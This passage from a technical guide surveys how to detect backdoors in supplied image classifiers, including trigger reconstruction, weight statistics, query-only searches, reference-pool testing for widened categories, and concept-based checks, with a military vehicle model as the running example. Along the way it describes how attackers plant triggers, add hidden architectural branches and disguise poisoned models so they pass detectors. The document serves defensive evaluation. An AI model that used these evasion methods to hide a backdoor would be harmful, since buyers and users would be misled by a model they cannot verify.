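| Patch | An orange square on the roof | Little, unless the patch is large |
| Blend | A faint second picture over the whole image | The mask has to cover everything |
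| Filter | A sepia tint | There is no particular place to look |
| Warp | A slight bending of the image | No fixed set of colours reproduces it |
| Learned change | Tiny adjustments to most pixels | A small mask favours big changes to a few pixels |

Any kind of trigger can send each class to a different label rather than all of them to one. In models that locate objects as well as name them, a trigger can also move an object's box, add a false box or delete a real one. Reese and colleagues show a model that finds every zebra in a photograph except the one with a patch on it. A similar backdoor in a military system could make it miss a tank without misclassifying anything.

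The test can miss large triggers because it depends on one mask being smaller than the rest. In a traffic-sign model, Wang and colleagues could not detect the backdoor when the trigger was larger than 14 by 14 pixels, about a fifth of the image. In the large face model, they detected triggers covering up to 39% of the image because the masks for clean labels were also larger.

The test can also miss backdoors when several labels have them. Once more than 8 of the 43 traffic-sign labels had their own trigger, small masks were too common for the test to flag. The search still reconstructed every trigger, so a person could have found them by looking at the patterns. The vehicle model has only four classes, so backdoors for two of them would affect half the classes, and the test could miss them.

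Reese and colleagues identify another weakness, which is that several triggers can force the same label. Wang and colleagues used nine triggers, each a white square in a different position, to force one traffic-sign label, and a single search found only one of them. Finding one trigger is enough to show that the model has a backdoor, but an evaluator who warns drivers only about that marking will miss the other eight.

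### Triggers that cover the whole image

Reese and colleagues call filters that recolour the whole image "instagram triggers". Searches for a compact patch tend to miss them because the change is spread across the image. In *Rethinking the Reverse-engineering of Trojan Triggers*, Wang, Mei and colleagues likewise report that earlier methods miss changes of style because they assume a fixed pattern in the image.

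FeatureRE, the method from Reese and colleagues, also looks at the network's internal activity. They noticed that images with a trigger tend to lie on a flat surface, or hyperplane, in the space of internal features, and used this to guide the search. They report a detection accuracy of 93% across several datasets and attacks. A later method, UNICORN, searches for a transformation of the image together with the mask and pattern. The triggers it reconstructed made the model output the attacker's label 95.6% of the time on average. That figure is for models known to have a backdoor, so it doesn't measure how often UNICORN would raise a false alarm.

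Vision-language models need another kind of search. The widely used model CLIP converts images and phrases into lists of numbers and gives an image the label whose phrase matches it best. A supplier can adapt CLIP to a new task by prompt tuning, which leaves CLIP's own weights unchanged and trains a small extra network to adjust the phrases for each image. *CLIP-Inspector* (Jindal, Anand and colleagues, 2026) studies backdoors that sit entirely in this extra network. The trigger hardly changes CLIP's representation of the image, but it changes the phrases enough to produce the wrong label. Methods that look for damage to CLIP itself therefore miss these backdoors.

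CLIP-Inspector drops the mask and lets every pixel change slightly. For each label *t*, it looks for one alteration δ that gives

max (1/*n*) Σ [ *s*ₜ(*x* + δ) − max *s*𝒸(*x* + δ) ], with ‖δ‖∞ ≤ 4/255,

where *s*ₜ is the match between the image and label *t*, and the second term is the best match among the other labels. The search uses 1,000 unlabelled images of unrelated things and takes only 32 steps per label. CLIP-Inspector then scores each label by how often the alteration works on new images and how easily the search found it. A label that scores at least two standard deviations above the average counts as a backdoor.

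In tests on ten datasets, CLIP-Inspector correctly classified 47 of 50 models as backdoored or clean. Its AUC, the chance that a random backdoored model gets a more suspicious score than a random clean one, was 0.973. An adapted version of Neural Cleanse had an AUC of 0.495, no better than guessing, and a third method had 0.687. The AUC is more informative than the accuracy here because 40 of the 50 models seem to be backdoored, so calling every model backdoored would have been 80% accurate.

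The default threshold wouldn't work for the vehicle example. With four classes, no score can be more than 1.73 standard deviations above the average, so every model would pass. Jindal and colleagues suggest setting the threshold from models whose status is known, when these are available. With so few classes, that would be essential.

### Reading the weights

In weight analysis, the evaluator looks for statistical traces of a backdoor without running the model. The evaluator starts with a reference pool of clean and backdoored models and summarises each layer of each model. The summary includes figures such as the layer's largest, smallest and average weight, and its singular values, which measure how strongly the layer stretches its input in different directions. The evaluator then trains an ordinary classifier on these figures to tell clean models from backdoored ones. Building the pool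 takes a lot of computation, but checking each new model afterwards is quick.

Reese and colleagues also describe a check that can work without a pool. If a trigger turns every class into one label, the network has to assign that label to a very wide range of inputs. Positive weights then tend to build up in that label's row of the final layer. The evaluator adds up each row and applies Dixon's Q test, which divides the gap between the most extreme value and its neighbour by the full range. For row sums of 11, 12, 13 and 30, Q is 17/19, or 0.89, which is above the 95% cutoff of about 0.83 for four values. The orange stripe might not produce such a clear outlier, because it adds only striped ambulances to the military-truck class.

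A reference pool is most useful when its models resemble the suspect one. One method fed models' weights to a linear classifier. Its AUC was 0.99 on image classifiers from the TrojAI programme's September 2022 round and 0.96 on object detectors from August 2022, but only 0.52 on object detectors from February 2023. The August detectors came in two designs trained on one dataset, while the February ones varied more in both design and data.

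It also helps if the models started from the same public model. Their weights then correspond, and subtracting the public model's weights shows what training changed. Models trained from random starting points may have similar neurons in a different order. Sorting the weights within each layer can partly correct for this, and it raised the AUC for one set of digit classifiers from 0.54 to 0.87. But sorting discards each weight's position, and it lowered the AUC from 1.00 to 0.80 for one set of models that started from the same public model. An evaluator should ask the supplier which public model, if any, the models started from.

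Large models are harder to check this way. When Reese and colleagues kept the dataset and trigger the same, detection got worse as the models grew. A large network has more weights than a simple task needs, so a backdoor can consist of tiny changes spread over many of them. This may not be the only reason, since larger models also produce more summary figures and the classifier needs a larger pool to learn from them. A huge public network adapted to recognise four kinds of vehicle would be hard to check.

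Weight analysis gives the evaluator a probability that the model contains a hidden trigger, but it doesn't recover a trigger to try on new images. Reese and colleagues suggest using it as a quick first check, then following up with trigger reconstruction, which takes longer but can produce evidence that a supplier would find hard to dismiss.

### Scores in the TrojAI programme

In each round of TrojAI, IARPA's programme on hidden faults, teams received a set of unfamiliar models and had to estimate the probability that each one had a backdoor. The table gives the AUC for trigger reconstruction and related methods on images, with the cross-entropy in brackets. Cross-entropy penalises confident mistakes, and lower is better. Answering 50% for every model would score 0.69.

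| Round | Purdue | SRI International | Indiana University Bloomington |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image classification, June 2020 | 0.91 (0.30) | – | – |
| Image classification, August 2020 | 0.91 (0.34) | 0.88 (0.47) | 0.71 (6.19) |
| Image classification, December 2020 | 0.92 (0.32) | 0.91 (0.37) | 0.65 (1.54) |
| Image classification, February 2021 | 0.90 (0.32) | 0.93 (0.34) | 0.61 (1.35) |
| Image classification, September 2022 | – | 0.86 (0.48) | – |
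| Object detection, August 2022 | 0.96 (0.17) | – | – |
| Object detection, February 2023 | 0.93 (0.28) | – | – |

The Indiana team's detector had a cross-entropy of 6.19, far worse than it would have scored by answering 50% every time, even though its AUC was better than chance. It must have been almost certain about some models and wrong. A buyer who used its probabilities directly could have made worse decisions than one who ignored them.

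Reese and colleagues present these as rounds where the methods performed acceptably, so the gaps may include some poor results. Neither approach is always better. The linear weight method scored 0.99 on the September 2022 image classifiers, compared with the 0.86 in the table, but only 0.52 on the February 2023 object detectors, where Purdue scored 0.93.

Purdue's result on object detectors depended on a much faster search. Existing scanners averaged 50 hours per model, and the limit in the August 2022 round was ten minutes. Purdue's method, ODSCAN, finishes in a few hundred seconds. It first picks the pairs of classes most likely to be involved, then concentrates on the boxes whose labels are closest to changing. Some patches fool even clean detectors more than half the time, so ODSCAN checks the detector's confidence as well as how often the patch works.

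Trigger reconstruction was arguably the programme's most successful approach, especially as the models got larger. But it still needs a lot of computing power and careful tuning, and large models need more of both.

### Backdoors that these searches may not find

An attacker can also change the structure of the network, for example by adding a branch that does nothing until the trigger appears. Childress, Collyer and Knapp (2025), in *Architectural Backdoors in Deep Learning*, find that trigger reconstruction rarely works against such backdoors. Retraining doesn't reliably remove them either. In one experiment they cite, researchers reset all the weights and retrained the network on clean images, and the trigger still worked 96.2% of the time. After the same treatment, an ordinary backdoor worked less than 2% of the time.

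The evaluator should compare the network's structure with the published design the supplier says they used. The comparison has to be systematic, because only 37% of professional reviewers in one study noticed an added branch. Automatic scanners can help, but they also flag harmless models. One scanner has reported suspicious branches in public models, though nobody has publicly shown that an attacker could activate them.

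Childress and colleagues also cite work by Shafi Goldwasser and colleagues showing that, for at least some kinds of model, an attacker can edit the weights so that no practical test can distinguish them from clean ones. Finding nothing suspicious in the weights therefore can't rule out a backdoor planted by a sufficiently skilled attacker.

### When the buyer can only send queries

Some suppliers provide only an online service or a sealed program, so the buyer can't compute gradients. DeBackdoor searches for triggers using only the model's outputs. The evaluator chooses a general kind of trigger, such as a patch or a filter, and the search proceeds as follows:

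1. Start with a random trigger of that kind.
2. Make a small random change to its colour, shape or position.
3. Add the old and new versions to a small batch of clean images and query the model.
4. Keep the new version if it works better. Early in the search, sometimes keep it even if it works worse.
5. Repeat, accepting worse versions less and less often.

The fourth step keeps the search from settling too early on a poor trigger. DeBackdoor decides which version of the trigger works better using a smoothed form of the attack success rate, because a small improvement rarely changes any labels and so would usually leave the ordinary rate the same.

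Popovic and colleagues report almost perfect detection across a wide range of attacks, models and datasets, including triggers tied to one source class. But the search covers only the kinds of trigger the evaluator thought to include. It also needs the model's probabilities, which some services don't provide. *AEVA* (2021) uses only the predicted label. It makes many random changes to an image to estimate which parts matter, then looks for a class with abnormally extreme values. Its developers say that large triggers and backdoors for several labels can weaken it, though they consider such attacks too conspicuous to be practical.

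DeBackdoor can need many queries, roughly the number of steps times the number of images in a batch. If the program stores the old version's score, a search of 5,000 steps with 50 images would take 250,000 queries, and searching all twelve pairs of vehicle classes would take 3 million.

Hwang and Seok (2026), in *What Response Marginals Miss*, give a formula for a simpler method, which tries triggers at random. Let ρ be the share of possible triggers that work, δ the acceptable chance of failure, and η the smallest distance between any trigger's success rate and the threshold for calling it a working trigger. It is then enough to try *K* triggers on *r* images each, where

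*K* = (1/ρ) ln(2/δ) and *r* = (1/2η²) ln(4*K*/δ),

both rounded up. Suppose working triggers succeed at least 90% of the time, others succeed at most 10% of the time, and the threshold is 50%, so η is 0.4. If one possible trigger in a thousand works, a 5% chance of failure requires 3,689 triggers on 40 images each, or about 148,000 queries. If only one in a million works, it takes about 225 million. An evaluator could save many of these by dropping any trigger that fails on its first few images.

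A search that uses each answer to choose the next query can need far fewer queries, but Hwang and Seok prove that the reduction depends on what can be learned from the wrong answers. They constructed two artificial sets of 48 possible models in which every trigger had the same success rate and every query returned each label equally often overall. Finding a working trigger took at most 5 queries in one set and 15 in the other when the model's exact label was available, but up to 47 in both when the search could only check whether the model gave the attacker's label. An evaluator should therefore record the exact label even when the trigger fails.

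Paired tests of suspected markings take far less computation than any of these searches. Testing each of 200 listed roof markings on the same ten ambulance images takes 2,010 queries, including ten for the unmarked images.

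## Detecting a category that has been widened to include unrelated things

Trigger reconstruction looks for something that changes a vehicle's label when added to its image. An adversary can also leave the vehicles' labels unchanged and train the model to put unrelated objects in one of its classes. The four-class vehicle model gives every image one of its four labels, even an image of a fishing boat. If the adversary trains it to label fishing boats as military trucks, accuracy hardly changes, because the test set for a vehicle classifier doesn't include boats.

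### What the attacker adds

Berta, Danner and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Semantic Backdoors in a Mystery Shopping Scenario*, define a semantic backdoor by what happens to the training data. If *D* is the clean training set, the attacker trains the model on

*D*ₚ = *D* ∪ *B*,

where *B* is a set of extra images that all carry the label of one chosen class, *t*. The extra images show some foreign kind of thing, and the original images keep their correct labels. The learned category *t* then covers both what it should cover and the foreign things. The attacker has a reason to pick something unlike any of the listed classes, because an overlap would lower the model's accuracy on its real task.

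Other researchers use the term for a rare feature within a listed class. Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues (2018), in *How To Backdoor Federated Learning*, give the example of a model that labels all purple cars, or all cars with a racing stripe, as birds. The main example in Sun, Sun and colleagues (2024), *Neural Network Semantic Backdoor Detection and Mitigation*, is green cars labelled as frogs. Bagdasaryan and colleagues point out that the attacker can choose a feature that only the attacker would supply, such as a special hat, or one that occurs naturally. If the feature occurs naturally, the model fails whenever it appears, even if the attacker does nothing.

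The table compares these backdoors with other faults, using invented examples.

| Fault | What the model mislabels | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Widened category | A foreign kind of thing | Fishing boats read as military trucks |
| Backdoor on a natural feature | Members of a listed class that share the feature | Ambulances on sand read as military trucks |
| Patch trigger | An image to which someone has added a pattern | Vehicles with a printed square on the roof read as military trucks |
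| Co-occurrence trigger | Two familiar things in one picture | An ambulance next to a civilian truck read as a military truck |
| Natural error | Things that happen to resemble the class | Shipping containers read as civilian trucks |

*EX-RAY* (Liu, Shen and colleagues, 2021) describes a co-occurrence trigger in a face-recognition model. The model gives the attacker's label to any picture that contains two particular people, even if they look different from how they did in the training pictures.

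A natural error can closely resemble a planted one. In one experiment, researchers pasted a small patch showing the eyes and beak of a junco, a kind of bird, onto photographs of hummingbirds. A clean ImageNet model labelled 78% of the hummingbirds as juncos, because it had correctly learned what juncos look like.

The clearest way to tell natural errors from planted ones is to compare the model with one trained on clean data. In experiments by Berta and colleagues, poisoned models gave the attacker's label to about 90% of the foreign images, while clean models gave them that label about as often as expected by chance.

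### Why searches for small patterns miss it

The reconstructed masks for the four classes may look much like those from a clean model, because a backdoor for fishing boats doesn't create a small pattern that turns an ambulance into a military truck.

Sun and colleagues tested two trigger searches, Neural Cleanse and K-Arm, on 14 models with backdoors on natural features and seven clean models. Neural Cleanse flagged one backdoored model and three clean ones. K-Arm flagged seven backdoored models and three clean ones. Neither search fully identified any backdoor, although in one case K-Arm found the right target label but the wrong source class.

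Searching for larger patterns can also produce false positives, because such patterns can force a label in clean models too. When Liu and colleagues set a scanner to search for triggers of up to 3,200 pixels, it flagged more than 400 of the 552 clean models in one TrojAI round.

Sun and colleagues had much better results with their own method, SODA. It slightly raises the value of each neuron in one of the network's last layers and records how much each class's score changes, rather than searching for a pattern. A class whose score changes differently from the others is suspicious. SODA found all 14 backdoors, identified the right classes and flagged none of the clean models. It took less than three minutes per model.

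### The mystery shopping test

Berta and colleagues designed their test so that a consumer protection authority could check a company that trains models on its customers' data. The authority poses as an ordinary customer, orders a model and looks for a backdoor in it.

The authority knows the data and the training recipe, but it can't simply train the same model and compare the weights. Training on parallel hardware is hard to repeat exactly, so two honest runs give different models, and a dishonest provider can hide a backdoor in that variation. The authority therefore has to measure how much honest models differ from one another. It does this with a reference pool:

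1. Train 14 clean models with the agreed data and recipe, changing only the random starting weights and the order of the images.
2. Train 14 poisoned models in the same way, but for each one choose a class at random and add a foreign kind of image to it.
3. Measure the suspect model's distance from each clean model. The median of these distances is its score.
4. Score the models in the pool in the same way and find the threshold that best separates the clean ones from the poisoned ones.
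5. Classify the suspect as poisoned if its score is above the threshold.

The authority doesn't have to guess which unrelated things the provider added. In the CIFAR-10 experiments, each poisoned model had a different addition, drawn at random from CIFAR-100 groups such as "fruit and vegetables". For Imagenette, a set of ten ImageNet classes, the additions came from the other ImageNet classes.

The best threshold is the one with the highest value of Youden's J:

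J = true positive rate + true negative rate − 1.

The true positive rate is the share of poisoned models that the test flags, and the true negative rate is the share of clean models that it passes. J is the sum of these two rates minus 1, so a test that flags 13 of 14 poisoned models and passes 12 of 14 clean ones has a J of 0.93 + 0.86 − 1, or 0.79. A perfect test scores 1. A test that flags every model scores 0, as does guessing, on average. On the 21 models that Sun and colleagues used, K-Arm's J was 0.07 and Neural Cleanse's was −0.36.

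J gives equal weight to the two error rates. A buyer of a target recognition model might worry more about missing a backdoor than about rejecting a good model, and could set the threshold with a measure that gives missed backdoors more weight.

### Measuring the distance between two models

The authority shows both models the same set of probe images and compares their logits, the raw scores for each class before the model converts them into probabilities. For one image, the distance is

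*d* = 1 − (*z*₁ · *z*₂) / (‖*z*₁‖ ‖*z*₂‖),

where *z*₁ and *z*₂ are the two models' lists of logits. Suppose a clean vehicle model gives an image the scores 1, 2, 6 and 1, for armoured vehicle, military truck, civilian truck and ambulance. If the suspect gives 1, 6, 2 and 1, the distance is 1 − 26/42, or 0.38. If it gives 2, 4, 12 and 2, the distance is zero, because the scores are in the same proportions.

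The authority then combines the distances for all the probe images into one number. Berta and colleagues tried the average, median, maximum and standard deviation, and found the standard deviation the most reliable. This makes some sense, since the standard deviation is high when the distance between two models is small for most images but large for a few.

### Choosing the probe images

The probe images can be training images, test images, test images altered by an adversarial search, random noise, or "inverted" images, which the authority makes by working backwards from the suspect model.

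Inverted images are an attempt to discover what the provider added. For each class, the authority looks for an image that the model confidently puts in the class but represents internally in a very different way from a genuine member. If *h* is the internal representation of a genuine example, the method first finds a representation *ĥ* that gives

min [ γ · cos(*h*, *ĥ*) − *P*(*t* | *ĥ*) ],

where cos measures how similar the two representations are, *P* is the model's probability for the class, and γ is set to 0.1. A generator network then makes an image whose representation is close to *ĥ*. Berta and colleagues made ten such images for each class.

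In one poisoned model, the class "horse" also covered fruit and vegetables, and several of the inverted images for "horse" looked like fruit. An evaluator who saw boat-like shapes among the inverted images for "military truck" would know to test the classifier on pictures of boats.

An easier check is to show the vehicle model thousands of unrelated images and count how many it puts in each class. This could reveal a widened class because many of the poisoned models put all sorts of unrelated images in it, not just the kind the attacker had added. The counts mean little without a clean model for comparison, because clean models also put far more unrelated images in some classes than in others.

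### Results

Each model in a pool was treated as the suspect in turn, with the threshold set from the others. The table gives J for models with ordinary training and for models with adversarial training at a limit of 4/255. It shows only the best version of each method.

| Method | CIFAR-10, ordinary | CIFAR-10, adversarial | Imagenette, ordinary | Imagenette, adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pool, test images | 0.86 | 1.00 | 0.86 | 1.00 |
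| Pool, altered test images | 0.86 | 1.00 | 0.71 | 1.00 |
| Pool, inverted images | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.79 | 0.86 |
| Pool, random noise | 0.79 | 0.64 | 0.50 | 0.29 |
| ModelDiff | 0.79 | 1.00 | 0.29 | 0.79 |
| SCALE-UP | 0.43 | 0.29 | 0.50 | 0.21 |
| K-Arm | 0.36 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Ex-Ray | – | – | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| SODA | 0.07 | 0.14 | – | – |

ModelDiff, which compares how two models respond to altered images, did well on CIFAR-10. It also used the reference pool, so much of the advantage over the older detectors probably comes from having clean models for comparison. SCALE-UP was designed to detect suspicious images rather than suspicious models.

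SODA did far worse here than in its developers' own tests, although its J rose to 0.64 on CIFAR-10 models with stronger adversarial training. Sun and colleagues relabelled members of a listed class that shared a feature, while Berta and colleagues added things from outside all the classes. SODA may therefore work better on striped ambulances than on fishing boats. The mystery shopping experiments did not test the pool method on backdoors like the stripe.

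SODA also looks for one class that differs from the others, so widening every class can defeat it. When all ten CIFAR-10 classes were poisoned, its J was at most 0.21, while the pool method scored 1.00 with every kind of probe image except random noise.

The pool method also worked with other network designs on CIFAR-10. With test images as probes, J was 1.00 for a larger convolutional network and for a vision transformer, and 0.86 for a third design. For the third design, J fell to 0.21 with inverted images as probes.

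Detection was harder on other datasets. The best J was 0.79 for a classifier of dog breeds and 0.71 for one that recognised 100 people, each with a different kind of probe image. Vehicles seen from above may be more like dog breeds than like the varied classes of CIFAR-10. Adversarial training might have improved the dog and face results, since those models had only ordinary training.

### Why request adversarial training

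Berta and colleagues recommend that the authority order an adversarially trained model, because adversarial training raised J from 0.86 to 1.00 with test images on both CIFAR-10 and Imagenette. It also lowers accuracy on clean images, which doesn't matter to an authority that will never use the model but would matter to a buyer who wanted to test a model and then deploy it.

One possible explanation is that adversarial training makes unpoisoned models more alike, so a poisoned one is easier to spot. *Measuring Representational Robustness of Neural Networks Through Shared Invariances* (2022) found that adversarially trained models share more invariances (changes to an image that do not affect the model), even when their designs differ.

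That explanation doesn't fit all the evidence. *Revisiting the Relation Between Robustness and Universality* (Klabunde, Caspari and Lemmerich, 2025) found that more robust models agreed with one another more often on inverted images but less often on ordinary ones. This suggests that adversarial training should help most when the probes are inverted images. In the mystery shopping experiments on CIFAR-10, it helped when the probes were test images and made no difference when they were inverted images. The two studies made their inverted images differently and used different measures of similarity, so their results are only loosely comparable.

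Adversarial training may also make the inverted images easier for a person to recognise. Santurkar, Tsipras and Tran (2019), in *Image Synthesis with a Single (Robust) Classifier*, showed that a single adversarially trained classifier can generate realistic pictures.

### Providers who know the test

A provider who suspects that an order comes from the authority can deliver an honestly trained model. Berta and colleagues therefore suggest placing orders through subcontractors and keeping the test task secret.

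A provider could also try to make a poisoned model that passes. To test this, the team built poisoned models designed to be close to clean ones under the distance measure. They included 15 of these in a test set of 25 poisoned and 25 clean models. They counted only models whose backdoor still worked on at least a quarter of the foreign images.

| Method | J with a pool of 28 models | J with a pool of 180 models |
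|---|---|---|
| Inverted images | 0.68 | 0.72 |
| Test images | 0.39 | 0.48 |

A J of 0.72 means the test classified 43 of the 50 models correctly. K-Arm scored 0 on the same models and Ex-Ray at most 0.08. The larger pool included examples of the disguised models but improved the results only slightly.

Inverted images worked best here, although test images had done better against providers who didn't try to hide. The authority won't know which kind of provider it is dealing with, so it could run both versions and investigate if either raises an alarm, though this would produce more false alarms. Berta and colleagues acknowledge that someone may find a better disguise than theirs.

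### What a pool of 28 models can show

A J of 1.00 means that the test flagged all 14 poisoned models and passed all 14 clean ones. By the formula used earlier for error-free tests, 14 detections out of 14 give 95% confidence only that the true detection rate is at least

0.05^(1/14) = 0.81.

The test could therefore miss almost one in five poisoned models. The same limit applies to the clean models, so it could also reject almost one in five honest providers. Berta and colleagues treat the 28 results as a single sample and calculate that the true J could be as low as 0.80. To show that the detection rate is at least 95%, the test would have to detect 59 out of 59 poisoned models.

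Small differences in the results table mean little for the same reason. The gap between 0.86 and 1.00 amounts to two models out of 28. K-Arm's best score, 0.36, is barely distinguishable from guessing.

The team chose the distance measure and the standard deviation after trying 100 combinations of methods and probe images on four of the pools. That choice may partly explain some of the perfect scores, though the results with other network designs suggest it wasn't the only reason.

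These calculations also assume that future backdoors will resemble the ones in the pool. An attacker can add anything unrelated to the category, and training more models on additions from CIFAR-100 wouldn't show how well the test detects very different additions.

### Who can use the method

The method requires clean training data and the exact training recipe. A defence ministry that collects and labels its own overhead images, then pays a contractor to train a model on them, could meet both conditions. So could a company that rents a cloud training service. People who buy a finished model trained on the supplier's private data can't, nor can those who download a model from a public repository without its data and recipe.

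Having the supplier's data isn't enough if it is already poisoned. Suppose the buyer of the vehicle classifier trains a reference pool on the supplier's 100,000 images, including the 100 mislabelled striped ambulances. The supposedly clean models would learn the same fault as the suspect model, so the suspect would look normal when compared with them.

Departing from the agreed training recipe can also cause a false alarm. A provider who cuts costs by training for fewer passes than agreed may deliver a model that is far from the clean models. The customer has reason to complain about that, but it isn't evidence of a backdoor.

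Building the pool costs about 100 times as much as training one model. An authority can spread this cost over many providers, because the threshold works as long as the task stays secret. Building a pool makes less sense for a single buyer, who could instead train one clean model on trusted equipment and use that.

Buyers who have only the weights may have to rely on detectors that need no reference pool, and these can fail badly on natural triggers, which are concepts people can recognise, such as an engine or a mirror. *C² ATTACK* (Hu, Liao and colleagues, 2025) tested two of these detectors on ten image classifiers built from CLIP and backdoored with such triggers. SSL-Cleanse flagged one of the ten models and DECREE flagged none. Both detectors search for small patches. With only ten models tested, DECREE's true detection rate for such backdoors could be as high as 26%, but it would still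 miss most of them.

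## Checking which concepts the model uses internally

When a trigger is something people can name, such as an engine or a mirror, an evaluator who has the model's weights can test for it directly. The evaluator picks a concept, finds how the network represents it, and measures how that representation affects the score for each class. If orange stripes raise the military-truck score of ambulances, the learned category depends on something that isn't in the written definition.

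### Concept activation vectors

The standard method is TCAV, short for testing with concept activation vectors, which Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017) introduced in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*. To find out how the vehicle model uses red crosses, an evaluator would do the following:

1. Collect pictures that contain a red cross and random pictures that don't. They don't have to show vehicles, and 30 of each concept were enough in one of the original experiments.
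2. Run both sets through the network and record the activity of one layer.
3. Fit a linear separator, which is the flat boundary that best divides the two sets of records.
4. Take the direction at right angles to that boundary, pointing towards the red-cross pictures. This is the concept activation vector, *v*.
5. For each vehicle image, measure how a class's score changes when the layer's activity moves slightly in that direction.

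The last step computes

*S* = ∇*h*ₖ(*a*(*x*)) · *v*,

where *a*(*x*) is the layer's activity for image *x*, *h*ₖ turns that activity into the score for class *k*, and the gradient ∇*h*ₖ gives the effect of a tiny change in each neuron.

Suppose the layer has only three neurons and the red-cross direction is (0.8, 0.6, 0). For one image of an armoured vehicle, the gradient of the armoured-vehicle score is (−0.5, 0.1, 0.3). Then

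*S* = 0.8 × (−0.5) + 0.6 × 0.1 + 0 × 0.3 = −0.34.

The negative sign means that strengthening the "red cross" concept slightly lowers the armoured-vehicle score. The definition requires this, because an armoured carrier equipped and marked for the wounded counts as an ambulance.

The TCAV score is the share of a class's images for which *S* is positive. If *S* is positive for 240 of the 3,000 armoured vehicles in the test set, the score is 0.08. A score of 0.5 would mean that red crosses have no consistent effect. In that case, the evaluator should test the model on pictures of armoured carriers with painted crosses.

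A layer usually has far more neurons than the evaluator has pictures, so a separator can divide even two random sets of pictures, and a direction found that way is meaningless. Kim and colleagues therefore repeat the procedure, typically 500 times, with new random pictures each time. They keep a result only if the average score differs significantly from 0.5. The evaluator should also check that the separator works on pictures that weren't used to fit it.

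The direction can also capture the wrong concept. If most of the red crosses are on white roofs, *v* may partly represent white roofs. Comparing red crosses on white roofs with plain white roofs, instead of random pictures, would largely remove that problem. Another check is to sort unrelated images by how closely they match *v* and look at the top few. When Kim and colleagues sorted pictures of stripes by a "CEO" concept, the top three showed pinstripes.

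The standard score would probably miss the invented fault because it measures the military-truck score on images of military trucks, and the orange stripe affects only ambulances. The evaluator should instead measure the military-truck score on ambulance images, and do the same for every other ordered pair of classes. Even then, *S* describes only a very small step, so it could be close to zero if the backdoor does nothing until the stripe is fully present.

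### Checking TCAV against known answers

Kim and colleagues found that "red" mattered for fire engines and "striped" for zebras in a widely used ImageNet network. These results are reassuring, but they can't show that TCAV would be right when the answer is surprising.

A controlled experiment gives better evidence. The team put written captions on pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers and trained four networks, each on data with a different share of wrong captions. They then tested the networks on pictures without captions, which showed how much each network relied on the captions. The TCAV scores for cabs and cucumbers closely matched these results.

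The team also showed 50 people saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that most affect a network's score. People correctly judged whether the picture or the caption mattered more 52% of the time, about the same as guessing. They were about as likely to be very confident when they were wrong as when they were right.

### Models that must name concepts first

A buyer who commissions a new model can ask for one whose concepts are easier to read. In *Concept Bottleneck Models*, Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) split the classifier into two parts. The first predicts named concepts from the image, and the second predicts the class from those concepts alone. Training requires images labelled with both the concepts and the class.

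A bottleneck version of the vehicle model might use twelve yes-or-no concepts, such as "red cross", "tracks" and "gun barrel". These allow only 4,096 combinations, so the evaluator could compare the model's label for each one with the written definition, something no one could do for all possible images.

If "orange stripe" isn't one of the concepts, the second part can't respond to it directly. An adversary would have to corrupt the first part, for example by training it to report no red cross on striped ambulances. An evaluator who checked the concept list for such an image would see the false entry, but would first need a picture of a striped ambulance.

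This protection depends on the model's design. In two of the three versions that Koh and colleagues trained for classification, the second part receives a graded score for each concept instead of a yes or no, and those scores could carry other information. Some designs also add a direct route from the image to the label, which could carry information about the stripe. The evaluator should ask for a model with yes-or-no concepts and no direct route.

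It also helps to replace the predicted concepts with the true ones and see whether the labels improve. In a model that graded knee X-rays from 0 to 3, correcting two concepts reduced the typical error from more than 0.4 to about 0.3. In a version trained with little weight on the concepts, corrections made the grades slightly less accurate, so its concepts didn't quite match their names.

*Caption Bottleneck Models* (2026) reports a similar check on models that classify an image from a written caption. Adding one correct concept to the caption raised accuracy by 12 to 14 percentage points on images from the 20 most misclassified classes. The concept came from the known correct class, so the result shows that the caption's words affect the predicted label, but not that the model would be more accurate in use.

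Bottlenecks can lower accuracy somewhat. On photographs of 200 bird species, an ordinary network misclassified 17.5%, compared with 19.9% for a bottleneck model with both parts trained together and about 24% for models with the parts trained separately. On the X-rays, the bottleneck models did about as well as the ordinary one or slightly better.

The bird experiment also suggests caution about reading concepts from an ordinary network. Linear separators fitted to such a network got about 9% of the birds' attributes wrong, compared with 3% for the bottleneck models.

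Bottlenecks can reduce a model's reliance on irrelevant features. Koh and colleagues pasted each species onto its own kind of background for training, then shuffled the backgrounds for testing. The ordinary network misclassified 62.7% of the test images, and the bottleneck models misclassified 48% to 50%. The bottleneck models were clearly still using the background, or it was at least interfering with their predictions.

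### Attacks on the concepts

Using named concepts doesn't necessarily make a model harder to fool. In *Interpretable but Fragile*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026) compared ordinary networks with bottleneck models built from the same networks. They used an image generator to alter images in two ways, by slightly shifting the generator's internal code and by flipping named concepts such as a bird's colour.

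Random changes to the bird images altered the bottleneck model's label more often than the ordinary network's at every strength, though only one of the differences was statistically significant. Against changes found by adversarial search, the bottleneck model was more robust to shifts in the code but less robust to concept changes. On a set of ten easily distinguished classes, random changes hardly affected either model. An evaluator should therefore run the targeted searches described earlier on a bottleneck model too.

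Sridhar (2026), in *When Interpretability Becomes a Liability*, tries to harden the concept layer with a method called SPECTRA. It starts from the smallest change in the concept values that would move an image from its correct class *y* to another class *t*. When the second part of the model is linear, the size of that change is

(*m* + ε) / ‖*w*ₜ − *w*ᵧ‖,

where *m* is the correct class's lead over *t*, the two *w*'s are the classes' lists of weights, and ε is a small extra margin. SPECTRA adds a term to the training loss that rewards larger values of this distance. The table shows some of the results for 15 bird species described by 312 attributes.

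| Weight on the extra term | Accuracy (%) | Computed distance |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 72.2 | 0.46 |
| 0.079 | 70.7 | 1.97 |
| 0.083 | 70.2 | 14.30 |
| 0.100 | 61.6 | 4,249.58 |
| 0.300 | 54.9 | 49,129,937 |

Sridhar recommends the third setting, which lowers accuracy by two points. The paper's abstract reports a distance above 4,200 and an accuracy loss of at most 2.2%, but no setting in the table achieved both.

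The larger distances also can't be literal. Each of the 312 concept values lies between 0 and 1, so two sets of values can be at most √312, or about 17.7, apart. If the nearest other label were 4,250 away, the model would give every image the same label and could not be 61.6% accurate on 15 species. The margin ε may explain these distances. Shrinking all the weights and constants in the second part by the same factor leaves every label unchanged but makes a fixed margin harder to reach, so the computed distance grows even though the model is no harder to fool.

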